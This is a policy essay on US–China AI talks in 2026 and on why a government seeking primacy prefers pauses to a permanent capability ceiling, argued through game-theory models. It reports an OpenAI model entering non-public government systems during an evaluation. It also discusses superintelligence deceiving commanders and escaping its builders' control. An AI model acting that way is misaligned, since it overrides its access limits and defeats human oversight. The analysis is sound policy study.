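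### What the measures have in common

| Measure in 2026 | Does it cap capability? | When does it end? | Does it depend on China? | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early access to models (June 2) | No. The government may examine a model for up to 30 days | The order has no end date | No | Voluntary |
| Withdrawal of Fable and Mythos (June 12) | No. It cut off access to two finished models | It ended on June 30 | No, though it applied to all foreign nationals | Compulsory |
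| White House accord (September 29) and its deadlines | No. Companies, auditors and boards supervise | No end date | No | Voluntary |
| NSA's reported request on cryptography (December) | Only in one field of research | No end date reported | No condition reported | Request; the companies announced no pause |
| Amodei's proposed law (November) | Case by case, if officials block a training run | Each wait would last 60 to 90 days | It would be a domestic law | Proposal only |

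The government's own measures place companies under supervision, delay access to a model or restrict a particular dangerous ability. The government acted most forcefully where it could identify a specific danger. That was also true of the Action Plan, whose strictest safety rule concerned orders for custom DNA.

Restrictions of this kind can multiply without limiting how capable models become. Fable was a version of Mythos with extra safeguards, so Anthropic had limited what the public could do with the model, but the stronger Mythos still existed. A government could demand similar safeguards for biology, chemistry and codebreaking while the underlying models kept improving.

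Defenders of this approach have a good case. Companies know their unreleased models better than any official does, and they may have to pay for the damage a bad model causes. When the government saw a specific threat in June, it acted the same day, which gives the voluntary promises some backing. A general slowdown would have immediate drawbacks, including a smaller lead over China, to prevent a danger that Trump and many of his advisers do not expect. The accord's signatories have also already accepted that laws may follow if it fails.

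Critics see the arrangement as self-policing, a term Trump himself used as praise. Brendan Steinhauser, who leads the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, says the companies "cannot be trusted to do the right thing voluntarily". Under the accord, each company hires its own auditor, who reports to a committee of the company's board. Critics also consider June's intervention a poor substitute for rules because it came without published reasons or a settled standard. Anthropic said at the time that it wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

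In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a stricter proposal, a draft bill that would require frontier AI companies to hire auditors licensed by CAISI, the government's AI testing centre. The auditors would judge whether a company's precautions were good enough to prevent a catastrophe. An aide to Trahan told Transformer that the final version would force companies to follow the auditors' advice. In return, the bill would block state laws on AI model development for three years. House Democrats signalled strong opposition, and Republican leaders were reportedly sceptical.

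Compulsory audits would address most of the complaints about self-policing, but a company could still build superintelligence if it persuaded an auditor that its precautions were adequate. The argument for a permanent ceiling is that no auditor could know whether the precautions were adequate.

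## What limits has Washington been willing to discuss with Beijing?

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 before December: in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on November 19. Their officials discussed AI at the first meeting, and the two leaders discussed it themselves at the other two. The two governments agreed to keep talking about AI's risks and to warn each other of serious incidents. According to the American side, they also agreed that people must stay involved in military decisions that use AI. Neither government has publicly offered to limit how capable its own models may become.

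### Beijing, May 2026

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has led the American side of the AI talks. In an interview during the Beijing summit, reported in CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026), he said the two countries would establish a protocol on AI safety. He called the dialogue "wholesome" and said it was possible because the United States was "in the lead".

Scholars at Fudan University (2026) thought the summit had helped bring AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for talks between the two governments. But DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum of specialists hosted by Stanford University, called the promise of the new channels for dialogue "uncertain". In June, Bessent said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026).

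Washington made a more specific proposal in September, after the Chinese model Kimi K3 had begun beating American models on some benchmarks over the summer. This suggests that American willingness to talk did not depend on a comfortable lead. Bessent may have mentioned the lead mainly to reassure Americans that talking to China was not a sign of weakness.

### Washington, September 2026

A few days before Xi's state visit, Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in Manhattan. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the two sides kept chip export controls out of the discussion. China's commerce ministry described an exchange during that month's trade consultations as the countries' first dialogue on AI (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Economic officials were therefore running the AI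 talks without negotiating over the chips that largely determine who can train the best models.

*U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) reports that Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed AI agents that nobody controls, as well as terrorists or other groups using AI for cyber or biological attacks. A year earlier, Kratsios had dismissed "so-called existential risk" at the Security Council. The administration was now willing to discuss a form of loss of control with its main rival, though uncontrolled agents are not the same as human extinction.

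Bessent thought Beijing had become more receptive because it "didn't realize how powerful their open source models are". He cited an incident in which Kimi had sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic. He also worried about Chinese models "80%, 90% as powerful" as American ones, which anyone in the world could import "without guardrails". Rules for such models would restrict Chinese companies more than American ones, so Washington could support them without giving up any of its lead.

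ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the closely matching statements that the two governments issued after the summit. Both announce a dialogue on AI's "risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House wrote that the next exchange would take place "by November", while the Chinese State Council wrote "in November".

The American and Chinese accounts of the talks differ mainly in the name. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House called them the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said the two sides had agreed to refer to AI as "super intelligence". The Chinese statement calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", and *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, does not use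 the new term either. Despite its American name, the dialogue covers AI in general and is not a negotiation about superintelligence.

The summit "produced no major breakthroughs", according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, which could matter if an AI incident looked like an attack.

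Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new AI guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (ChinaTechNews, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Within a week of Xi's departure, he had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026).

Trump's refusal to do joint safety work is consistent with the September agreement, because rival governments can exchange warnings without working together on safety. But the refusal suggests that he saw the warning channel as the limit of cooperation, and a shared ceiling would require far more joint work than the channel does.

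### Plans for the November dialogue

In a speech on November 10, Bessent said Washington expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". It also expected them to set up a direct channel so that either country could promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving its models, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). He warned that "we should harbor no illusions" about the countries' differences. ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) noted that the plan included no commitment to slow AI development.

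The fullest account of Chinese aims comes from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster. Citing people involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side, 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What will China and the US discuss in November's AI dialogue?") describes three tasks:

1. The two countries should agree on how to classify and grade AI risks, including which kinds of model behaviour count as a serious loss of control.
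2. They should settle which incidents a government must report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if it fails to report one.
3. They should place AI governance in a wider framework in which China takes a full part and more countries have a say.

The Chinese plan is stricter than Bessent's on incidents. Bessent described a way for each side to alert the other, whereas Yuyuan Tantian wanted a binding duty to do so and argued that an oral promise would not be enough. The plan is not an official negotiating position, but it at least raises the questions that an enforceable agreement would have to answer.

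The third task would be harder for Washington to accept. China's foreign ministry said in September it was willing to continue the bilateral dialogue but wanted the UN to be the "main channel" for governing AI (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). The Trump administration has repeatedly rejected global governance of AI. A two-country arrangement avoids that dispute for now.

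It is unclear whether the November dialogue took place separately from the Shenzhen summit. On October 8, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson declined to say when it would happen or whether senior officials would attend, and referred the reporter to the responsible department (华尔街见闻's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*, from the financial news site Wallstreetcn). The governments had not announced a separate date by November 17, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Bessent had said the summit would advance the dialogue, so the leaders' conversation there may have counted as the exchange. By early December, there was no public sign that the dialogue had produced a text.

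### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump told NBC after the meeting that he and Xi had talked about "SI" and thought it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails". He added that "we didn't get into the definition" of that minimum, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The remark was a change of tone from September, when he had been reluctant to add any guardrails. But he made it on the same day that he promised APEC's leaders he would block international control of AI.

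Bessent gave a more specific account the next day, telling CNBC that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He counted this among the major achievements of the trip (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Reuters report in AsiaOne, 2026).

The Chinese account of the meeting does not mention a military agreement or minimum guardrails. The full version, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* ("Xi Jinping meets US President Trump") (杨 and 王, 2026), reports Xi saying that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more, guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. It presents this as Xi's view, not as something the two countries had agreed. It uses "super intelligence" only when reporting Trump's remarks. He lists it with farm products and energy as a field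 for closer cooperation, which sounds more like trade than safety.

The omission does not prove Bessent wrong, since official summaries leave a good deal out. A second Reuters report, AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), lists other subjects missing from this summary, including chip controls and the trade truce. The two governments also agreed to draw up an action plan for "constructive strategic stability", which could eventually include AI, though the Chinese foreign ministry gave no details or timetable. Still, a promise that only one side has described publicly is weaker than the September agreement, which both governments announced in nearly the same words.

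Xi's phrase about human control is broader than Bessent's military rule, because it applies to all AI. Read literally, it would forbid anyone to build a superintelligence that people could not control. Bessent's hope of keeping human judgment "firmly in command" implies much the same. This would rule out superintelligence permanently only if people could never control one, and neither man addressed whether they could. The two governments have stated an aim without saying what they would do to achieve it.

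### Thresholds, staffing, verification and capability

Neither government has said publicly what would count as a reportable incident. EconoTimes mentions a June 2026 case in which an OpenAI model, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health insurance statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. If the service had been Chinese, it is unclear whether Washington would have had to report the incident to Beijing, because an official could accurately call it either a minor technical fault or an intrusion into a foreign government's computers.

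A government competing for a lead in AI would also have reasons to keep quiet about an escaped model, since reporting it would reveal what the model could do and where its developer's security was weak. A vague threshold for reporting would let each side decide case by case whether a warning is worth the embarrassment, so a clear one would make silence harder to excuse.

The governments have not said who would answer the line or what should happen after a warning. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argued that without shared criteria and a common understanding of how to respond, one country could mistake a technical event for an attack. If a Chinese company's AI agents accidentally began breaking into American power companies, a call from Beijing might prevent retaliation, but only if it reached someone who understood the problem and whom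 the president trusted. Washington would also have to believe the call, since a government that had launched such an attack deliberately would have good reason to call it an accident.

The published terms include no means of verification. Neither side has offered to let the other inspect a laboratory, check a test result or confirm that every serious incident has been reported. Exchanging best practices for testing would let each side learn how the other tests its models, but not what the tests found.

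No cap on capability appears in any of the accounts. Both countries could carry out everything they announced in 2026, report every incident promptly and test every model carefully, and still build superintelligence.

### What the military commitment shows

The commitment on military decisions has no announced end date, and Bessent said that competition for AI supremacy would not affect it. If his account is right, the United States has accepted a rule about AI that is meant to last. That is evidence against the claim that a government devoted to primacy rejects every lasting restriction, which is the simplest argument that Washington could never accept a permanent ceiling. There was also a precedent in November 2024, when President Biden and Xi agreed that people should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons.

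The scope of the new rule is less certain, because Bessent described it in different ways in the same interview. One version covers "any military decisions". The other covers only "major military actions", and he later described it as an agreement that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The broad version would require a person to take part each time a drone chose a target, while the narrow one would let a general order an attack and then leave thousands of drones to choose targets for days. A week after the summit, Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the commitment would work.

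The narrow version would require Washington to give up almost nothing. Presidents and generals already expect to decide whether to start a major operation, and the June 2026 security memorandum already required military AI to be controllable. The broad version could require a larger sacrifice. If American systems could choose targets faster and more accurately than Chinese ones, waiting for human approval would reduce that advantage.

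Both versions govern how a military uses AI, not what a company may build, so the United States can keep the rule permanently without giving up its lead. Bessent said the agreement had "nothing to do with competition", and in the same interview he said that American laboratories needed to maintain their technological lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. He could accept both a lasting rule and an open-ended race because the rule, unlike a permanent ceiling, would not interfere with the race.

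Washington accepted a military rule that is probably harder to verify than a cap on AI training would be. An outsider can hardly tell whether an officer thought about an AI system's recommendation or approved it without reading it. A very large training run is easier to detect because it needs thousands of advanced chips and a great deal of electricity. This suggests that difficulty of verification is not always what stops Washington from making a promise. However, if China secretly broke the military rule, the United States could still respond with its own weapons, whereas it might have no answer to a secret superintelligence.

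The rule would also do little about superintelligence itself. A commander who follows the advice of a system far more intelligent than any person is still "involved" in the decision. But if the system can deceive people or persuade them of almost anything, the commander's approval gives little protection.

### First steps, or a substitute for limits?

Some analysts see the 2026 agreements as a first step toward broader cooperation. Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management suggested an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". According to EconoTimes, Kyle Chan, of the Brookings Institution in Washington, said that cooperation might start with limited exchanges of nonsensitive technical information, but warned that distrust could hinder it.

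Yuyuan Tantian described how small steps could lead to larger ones. Without incident reports, governments have no record of cases from which to learn how the risks develop or how to control them. Similarly, before two governments could agree on a ceiling that forbids dangerous systems, they would need a shared definition of danger, tests that both trusted, and officials accustomed to dealing with each other. The Cold War precedent is somewhat encouraging, since Washington and Moscow opened their hotline in 1963 and first agreed to limit their long-range missiles nine years later. But the hotline did not cause the missile agreement, and there may not be nine years to reach an agreement on AI.

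Others expect the talks to manage the rivalry without changing it. *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026), from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, predicted after the Beijing summit that future meetings would focus on managing tensions and limiting risks, "not resolving core conflicts". Kuo Yu-jen, a Taiwanese political scientist quoted in the second Reuters report, said Xi's goal had been to "keep dragging things out and keep talking".

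On this view, the talks could make a real limit less likely. A hotline reduces the chance that an accident will start a war, which makes it safer for both countries to keep racing. Leaders can also point to the dialogue when people ask what they are doing about superintelligence. Bessent told Axios in October that "we want safe acceleration". Alerts and shared testing methods fit that aim because they make fast development less dangerous without slowing it.

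The record of 2026 fits this second view better, at least as a description of what Washington wants. Every measure it discussed left the American lead intact, it excluded chip controls from the talks, and Trump rejected joint safety work just after agreeing to the channel. But a later president could use the same channel, tests and definitions to negotiate a limit. The clearest sign of movement toward one would be an agreement that a developer must stop if tests produce certain results. Neither government has publicly proposed such an agreement. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

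## Why does seeking primacy favour limits that last only as long as the rival's?

Vice President Vance gave a simple version of the argument in May 2025, when Ross Douthat, a New York Times columnist, asked him whether the American government could take a pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because of the "arms race component". If the United States paused, he asked, "does the People's Republic of China not take a pause?" If it didn't, Americans might end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

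Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #117* (2025), took this as an "opening bid", meaning that Vance would accept a pause if it was necessary and China paused too. That goes beyond what Vance said, because he asked what China would do but didn't say what the United States would do if China agreed. But he treated a pause as a possible policy and named the condition it would depend on.

Vance was less open to the idea in September 2026, after the heads of the AI companies called for a slowdown. *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development* (Sunil, 2026) reports that he called their request for regulation a "Trojan horse" and said Americans "should not be scared". Citing CBS, *万斯称AI公司主动寻求监管像“特洛伊木马”，特朗普拒绝放缓AI发展* ("Vance says AI companies' request for regulation is like a 'Trojan horse'; Trump refuses to slow AI") (凤凰网, 2026) adds that he wanted any regulation to be wise and prudent, and insisted that the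 United States keep its lead.

Vance's question in Rome was about a pause. A permanent ceiling is even harder for a country that wants to stay ahead, as simple arithmetic shows.

### The lead in months

Suppose the best American models are 8 months ahead of the best Chinese ones (the numbers here are invented), and both countries advance at the same speed whenever they are working. The table shows each country's position in months of progress from China's starting point.

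| What happens | United States | China | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 8 | 0 | 8 months |
| The United States pauses alone for 3 months | 8 | 3 | 5 months |
| Both pause for 3 months, and each can verify it | 8 | 0 | 8 months |
| Both accept a permanent ceiling at the current American level | 8 | 8 | None, after 8 months |

The United States keeps all of its lead in a mutual pause if both countries stop where they are, but under a permanent ceiling it loses its whole lead in capability once China catches up. Setting the ceiling higher only postpones this. If the limit were a year of progress above today's best American models, the United States would reach it after 12 months and China after 20, and from then on they would be level.

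A government that measures its position by whether it has the best model, rather than by chips or sales, would therefore see little loss in the pause but would regard accepting the ceiling as giving up its primacy.

China's conduct matters even more if the American lead is smaller. The Asia Society analysis put the real gap in 2026 at two to three months, so a three-month pause by the United States alone would erase it.

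China has reason to dislike the kind of pause that suits Washington, because freezing an 8-month American lead would keep China 8 months behind. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) quotes Chinese experts who thought that the Americans calling for a slowdown and those opposing one shared the aim of containing China and preserving American "technological hegemony". Qi was writing for the Global Times, a state-run newspaper, so this may be partly propaganda, but the objection makes sense. A permanent freeze at unequal levels would protect the American lead even better than a pause, so China would have even less reason to sign it.

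### A choice under risk

The lead is only part of what a government has to consider, because racing could also end in catastrophe. Give each outcome an invented value for the United States:

- winning the race is worth 100;
- losing it to China is worth 0;
- a catastrophe, such as loss of control, is worth −100;
- a ceiling that both countries keep is worth 60.

Suppose racing has a chance *p* of ending in catastrophe, and the United States has an 80% chance of winning if it doesn't. Racing is then worth 80 × (1 − *p*) − 100 × *p*, or 80 − 180*p*. That is 80 with no risk of catastrophe and 26 with a 30% risk.

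The ceiling is the better choice when 80 − 180*p* is less than 60, that is, when *p* exceeds 20/180, or about 11%. A government that cares more about primacy will value the ceiling less, because the ceiling ends its lead. If the ceiling is worth only 40, the threshold doubles to 40/180, or about 22%. Such a government would still prefer the ceiling if the danger were above that threshold.

Much of the dispute is about *p*, the chance of catastrophe, rather than values. Trump, who called the warnings a hoax, evidently thinks *p* is close to zero. At zero, racing beats both versions of the ceiling. Someone who puts *p* at 10% is just below the lower threshold and far below the higher one.

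Stopping alone is much worse. If the United States stops and China doesn't, the best possible result is losing, worth 0, and there may still be a catastrophe in China. If the chance of catastrophe stays the same, stopping alone is worth −100*p*, which is worse than racing unless catastrophe is certain. Stopping alone is better only if America's withdrawal makes the race much safer. If it cut the chance of catastrophe from 60% to 20%, for example, racing would be worth −28 and stopping alone −20. Vance's question is therefore sensible even for an official who is very worried about AI.

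### Why a ceiling needs a lasting danger

A pause makes sense if racing is too dangerous now, but a permanent ceiling is better than a pause only if racing will always be too dangerous. Otherwise, the government could wait and resume later.

Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 30% today and research cuts it by a fifth each year, to 24% after one year, about 19% after two and just under 10% after five. A government that values the ceiling at 40 would want to stop today, because 30% is above its threshold of 22%, but to resume after two years, when racing would be worth about 45. A government that values the ceiling at 60 would wait five years, when racing would be worth about 62.

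Both governments could honestly say that superintelligence is too dangerous to build now, but both would refuse to give it up for good. To accept a permanent limit, they would have to believe that the chance of catastrophe will always exceed what they are willing to tolerate. That is true if nobody can ever control a superintelligence, but the failure to work out how so far does not show that it is impossible.

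The case for waiting could weaken if research makes no progress, since the pause would have to continue and would come to resemble a permanent limit. It could also weaken if companies that paused lost interest in safety research once they were no longer close to building anything that needed it. But neither risk requires a government to promise today that it will never resume development, so a government that wants to lead can treat both as reasons for a longer pause.

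### Undetected cheating

The calculation so far assumes that both countries keep their promises. Suppose instead there is a 20% chance that China secretly breaks the ceiling and wins. The ceiling is then worth 0.8 × 60 = 48 instead of 60, and the chance of catastrophe needed to justify it rises from 11% to about 18%. For the government that values a ceiling both countries keep at 40, the threshold rises from 22% to about 27%. These figures slightly overstate the case for the ceiling, because a secret project could also end in catastrophe.

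Cheating is a bigger problem for a permanent limit than for a temporary one because there is more time for it to succeed. If the chance of successful cheating were only 3% a year, the chance that it happened at least once would be 3% over a one-year pause but about 46% over 20 years. A secret project would also become easier to hide as training methods improved.

The same amount of cheating also does more damage under a ceiling than during a pause. If both countries paused while the United States had an 8-month lead, China would have to cheat successfully for more than 8 months to move ahead. Once a ceiling had made the two countries equal, one month of secret progress would put the cheater ahead.

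*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) explains that such a margin makes cooperation easier, because states that could survive being cheated can wait and see what the other side does. Its example is the American debate over the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States would be safe even if the Soviet Union got ahead, while supporters warned that if the Soviets were first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain". People who believe the AI race has a finish line are in the same position as those supporters.

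A limit that lasts only as long as the rival's partly solves this problem. If the United States may resume as soon as it catches China cheating, China gains less by cheating. This works only if someone detects the violation and the United States has kept enough chips and researchers to catch up. A country that wants primacy will therefore want to preserve its ability to race even while it is not racing. But that ability looks threatening to China, which cannot easily tell whether the United States is preparing to answer a violation or to commit one.

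### The security dilemma

Jervis calls this kind of problem the *security dilemma*, in which many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. Between the world wars, Britain did not want Japan to be insecure, but a navy large enough to protect British shipping could also threaten Japan. An American lead in AI has the same effect, because even if officials in Washington want it purely for defence, officials in Beijing have to consider what a later president could do with it.

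Jervis compares two games. In the *stag hunt*, hunters who all cooperate catch a stag and eat well, which is everyone's first choice. But if one leaves to chase a rabbit, the others get nothing, so a hunter who doubts the others will chase a rabbit too. In the *prisoner's dilemma*, each player would most like to cheat while the other cooperates. Both do better if they both cooperate than if they both cheat, but in a single round each does better by cheating, whatever the other does.

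The AI race could be either game, depending on the danger. Suppose a country that secretly broke the ceiling would be certain to win unless there was a catastrophe. Cheating would be worth 100 × (1 − *p*) − 100 × *p*, or 100 − 200*p*. With the ceiling worth 60 to each country, there are three cases:

- Below about 11%, the United States would rather race than have a ceiling at all.
- Between 11% and 20%, it would rather have a mutual ceiling than a race, but would most like to cheat while China kept its word. This is a prisoner's dilemma.
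- Above 20%, it would keep the ceiling even if it could cheat without getting caught. If China thought the same, this would be a stag hunt.

In the stag hunt, the ceiling depends on each government believing that the other sees the danger. It no longer depends on catching every violation, because neither government wants to commit one. A president who calls the danger a hoax gives China a reason to expect the United States to cheat, even if American officials privately take the danger seriously. Vance's fear that China won't pause could come from similar doubt, since Chinese policy documents hardly mention superintelligence and don't make clear how dangerous Beijing thinks it is.

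Jervis points out that leaders cannot bind their successors, even when both governments want to cooperate. Suppose Trump and Xi both came to think the chance of catastrophe was 30%. A pause of a year or two would depend mostly on them, but a permanent ceiling would depend on every later government in both countries, any of which might see less danger or more to gain.

Jervis also describes a mistake that still appears in arguments about AI. A 1903 British army memorandum on whether Britain should build a railway near the border between Persia and Afghanistan compared the outcomes if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did. It left out the possibility that neither would, which Jervis thought strongly biased the analysis. House Speaker Mike Johnson left out the same possibility when he argued that a moratorium would let China get ahead.

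### Relative gains

A government that wants primacy may refuse a ceiling even if China never cheats, because China would gain more from it. In *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, the international relations realist Joseph Grieco (1988) criticised theorists who assumed that states care only about their own returns. Realists treat relative gains as a frequent obstacle to cooperation.

On the earlier figures, if the chance of catastrophe is 30%, racing is worth 26 to the United States and −16 to China, which has only a 20% chance of winning if there is no catastrophe. The two countries could agree to a permanent ceiling, worth 60 to each, or to a pause that freezes the lead while research cuts the chance of catastrophe to 20%, after which both race.

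| Deal | American gain over racing now | Chinese gain over racing now |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent ceiling | 34 | 76 |
| Pause, then a safer race | 18 | 12 |

An American government that looked only at its own gain would choose the ceiling, which is worth nearly twice as much to it as the pause. One that wanted to stay ahead might choose the pause, because it is the only deal in which the United States gains more than China.

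Suppose a government gains *V* from a deal, its rival gains *W*, and the government puts a weight *k* on the difference. The deal is then worth *V* − *k*(*W* − *V*) to it. The ceiling is worth 34 − 42*k* and the pause 18 + 6*k*, so the government prefers the pause once *k* is above one third. Above about 0.8, it would rather race at once, with a 30% chance of catastrophe, than accept the ceiling. The clearest reason why seeking primacy favours temporary limits is that it can lead a government to prefer a deal that leaves its own country worse off, as long as its rival does even worse.

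China, by contrast, gains more from the ceiling than from the pause, both in absolute terms and relative to the United States. If the numbers are roughly right, the two governments could both want a limit and still fail to agree on one, because they would prefer different types.

Scholars disagree about how often concern about relative gains prevents cooperation. In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*, Grieco, Powell and Snidal (1993) debate two models in which this concern hinders cooperation more under some conditions than others. Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist argument, and that Powell's model, though useful, left out some reasons why states care about relative gains.

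Whether *k* should be high for AI depends on what China could do with its gain. In a race, the country that gets ahead might be able to dominate the other. Under a ceiling that holds, China's gain brings it level with the United States but no further. China's catching up would matter little to an American official content with a balance of power, but a great deal to an advocate of primacy.

### A model of the race itself

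The argument so far holds the chance of catastrophe fixed, but developers can raise it by cutting corners. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

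A success is worth 1 to the team that achieves it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for *enmity*. Enmity ranges from 0, when a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, when a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows how capable the other is, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader's safety level is *s*, the second team can overtake it only by choosing a level lower by Δ, so winning would be worth *s* − Δ to the second team. Letting the leader win would be worth *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the enmity between the teams. The second team therefore prefers to overtake only when *s* is greater than Δ/*e*. The leader sets its safety at that threshold, its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

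With a lead of 0.4 and the highest enmity, 1, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. Halving enmity raises safety to 0.8 and lowers the chance of disaster to 20%. Vance's remark about enslavement suggests an enmity close to 1, since he described losing to China as barely better than a catastrophe.

This model gives defenders of primacy a good argument. A country can take precautions without being overtaken only if it is far enough ahead of its rival. A mutual pause preserves that lead, whereas a ceiling lets the rival catch up. That does no harm while the ceiling holds, but if the ceiling collapsed after the two countries had become level, Δ would be 0 and the leader would take no precautions at all.

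Doubling the lead has the same effect on safety as halving the enmity, so a policy that doubled both America's lead and China's hostility would not improve safety. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries, merging projects or agreeing on common aims. Seeking primacy makes most of these difficult.

The paper's most surprising result is that disaster can be more likely when teams know how capable they all are. With two teams, maximum enmity and equal weight on capability and safety, the chance of disaster is one half if nobody knows how capable any team is, and two thirds if everybody knows. A team that knows its rival is close has a reason to cut corners, so inspectors could do harm by revealing that China was catching up. But they could also check that both countries had stopped, and the paper suggests that coordination could help teams agree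 not to race to the bottom. The result therefore supports limiting what inspectors report more than it supports having no inspectors.

The race model cannot show whether a state would accept a limit, because it assumes that some team always builds the AI. The paper acknowledges that the model gives every team the same enmity, leaves out uncertainty about capabilities, and skips to the final outcome instead of following the race over time. The model also excludes enmities above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to its rival's success.

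### What changes the result

Small changes in the invented values can move the threshold a long way. In the table, *p* is the chance of catastrophe and, unless stated otherwise, the ceiling is worth 60 if both countries keep it.

| Assumption | Value of racing | A ceiling is better when *p* is above |
|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 80 − 180*p* | 11% |
| Primacy matters more, so the ceiling is worth 40 | 80 − 180*p* | 22% |
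| China has a 20% chance of cheating and winning | 80 − 180*p* | 18% |
| Losing is as bad as catastrophe | 60 − 160*p* | 0% |
| Losing is as bad as catastrophe, and China has a 20% chance of cheating and winning | 60 − 160*p* | 20% |
| Winning is worth only 70 | 56 − 156*p* | 0%; the ceiling is better even without danger |

The fear of losing to China is a reason both for and against a ceiling. If losing would be as bad as a catastrophe, a race with a 20% chance of losing is a terrible gamble, and the United States should welcome any ceiling it can trust. But cheating would then also do far more harm, and a 20% chance of cheating is enough to raise the threshold from zero to 20%. Vance's worry is therefore a strong argument for verification, and a weaker one against a ceiling that inspectors could verify well.

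The value of winning is just as uncertain. In an interview carried by PBS, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, described a possible future in which the first country to reach superintelligence gains an "enduring advantage". In that future, winning could easily be worth 100. It would be worth much less if rivals could catch up quickly, and less too if superintelligence left no country with primacy, including the United States.

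The writer Sebastian Mallaby argued on a CFR podcast that the AI race may depend less on who builds the smartest model first than on which country puts AI to work across its economy. If he is right, a government seeking primacy might value the ceiling at 60 or more instead of 40.

The calculations also treat the United States and China as two unified players. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two barely controlled races at once, one between the superpowers and one between a handful of companies. An American company could lose from a ceiling that benefited the United States, and lobby against it. If a third country could build superintelligence, an agreement between Washington and Beijing would protect neither of them unless they could also stop that country, so the ceiling would be worth less than 60 to each.

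## Could the pursuit of primacy justify a permanent ceiling?

A government that wants to lead might still accept a permanent ceiling if winning would bring it nothing useful, if rivals would wreck any attempt to win, or if it could stay ahead without superintelligence. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, a think tank that does much of its work for the US government, have instead advised Washington to keep its options open.

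### A victory the winner could not use

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, start from two assumptions that people who want the United States to race usually make:

1. Superintelligence would give the first state to build it a *decisive military advantage*, enough to defeat even a nuclear-armed rival.
2. States know this, act rationally and care most about their own survival.

Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who accepts both assumptions should expect a race to create three dangers, and that a state would have to survive all three to win. They don't defend either assumption.

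One danger is war. If an American superintelligence could disarm China, Chinese leaders would have good reason to stop the project before it was finished. They might try cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even small nuclear weapons, hoping to keep the war limited. The United States could escape this danger if China didn't understand what superintelligence meant, but then there would be no Chinese rival to race against. It could try to work in secret, but the enormous data centres it needed would be hard to hide. China might also hold back because it expected to win, but then the race would be so close that neither side would have time for safety. Better security could stop China from keeping up by stealing the research, but that would give it more reason to attack. Rendall and colleagues add that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

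Another danger is loss of control. A system able to defeat any army could also defeat the country that built it. A decisive advantage would probably require very fast progress, because rivals could keep up with gradual progress. The faster AI improves, the less time researchers have to learn how to control it.

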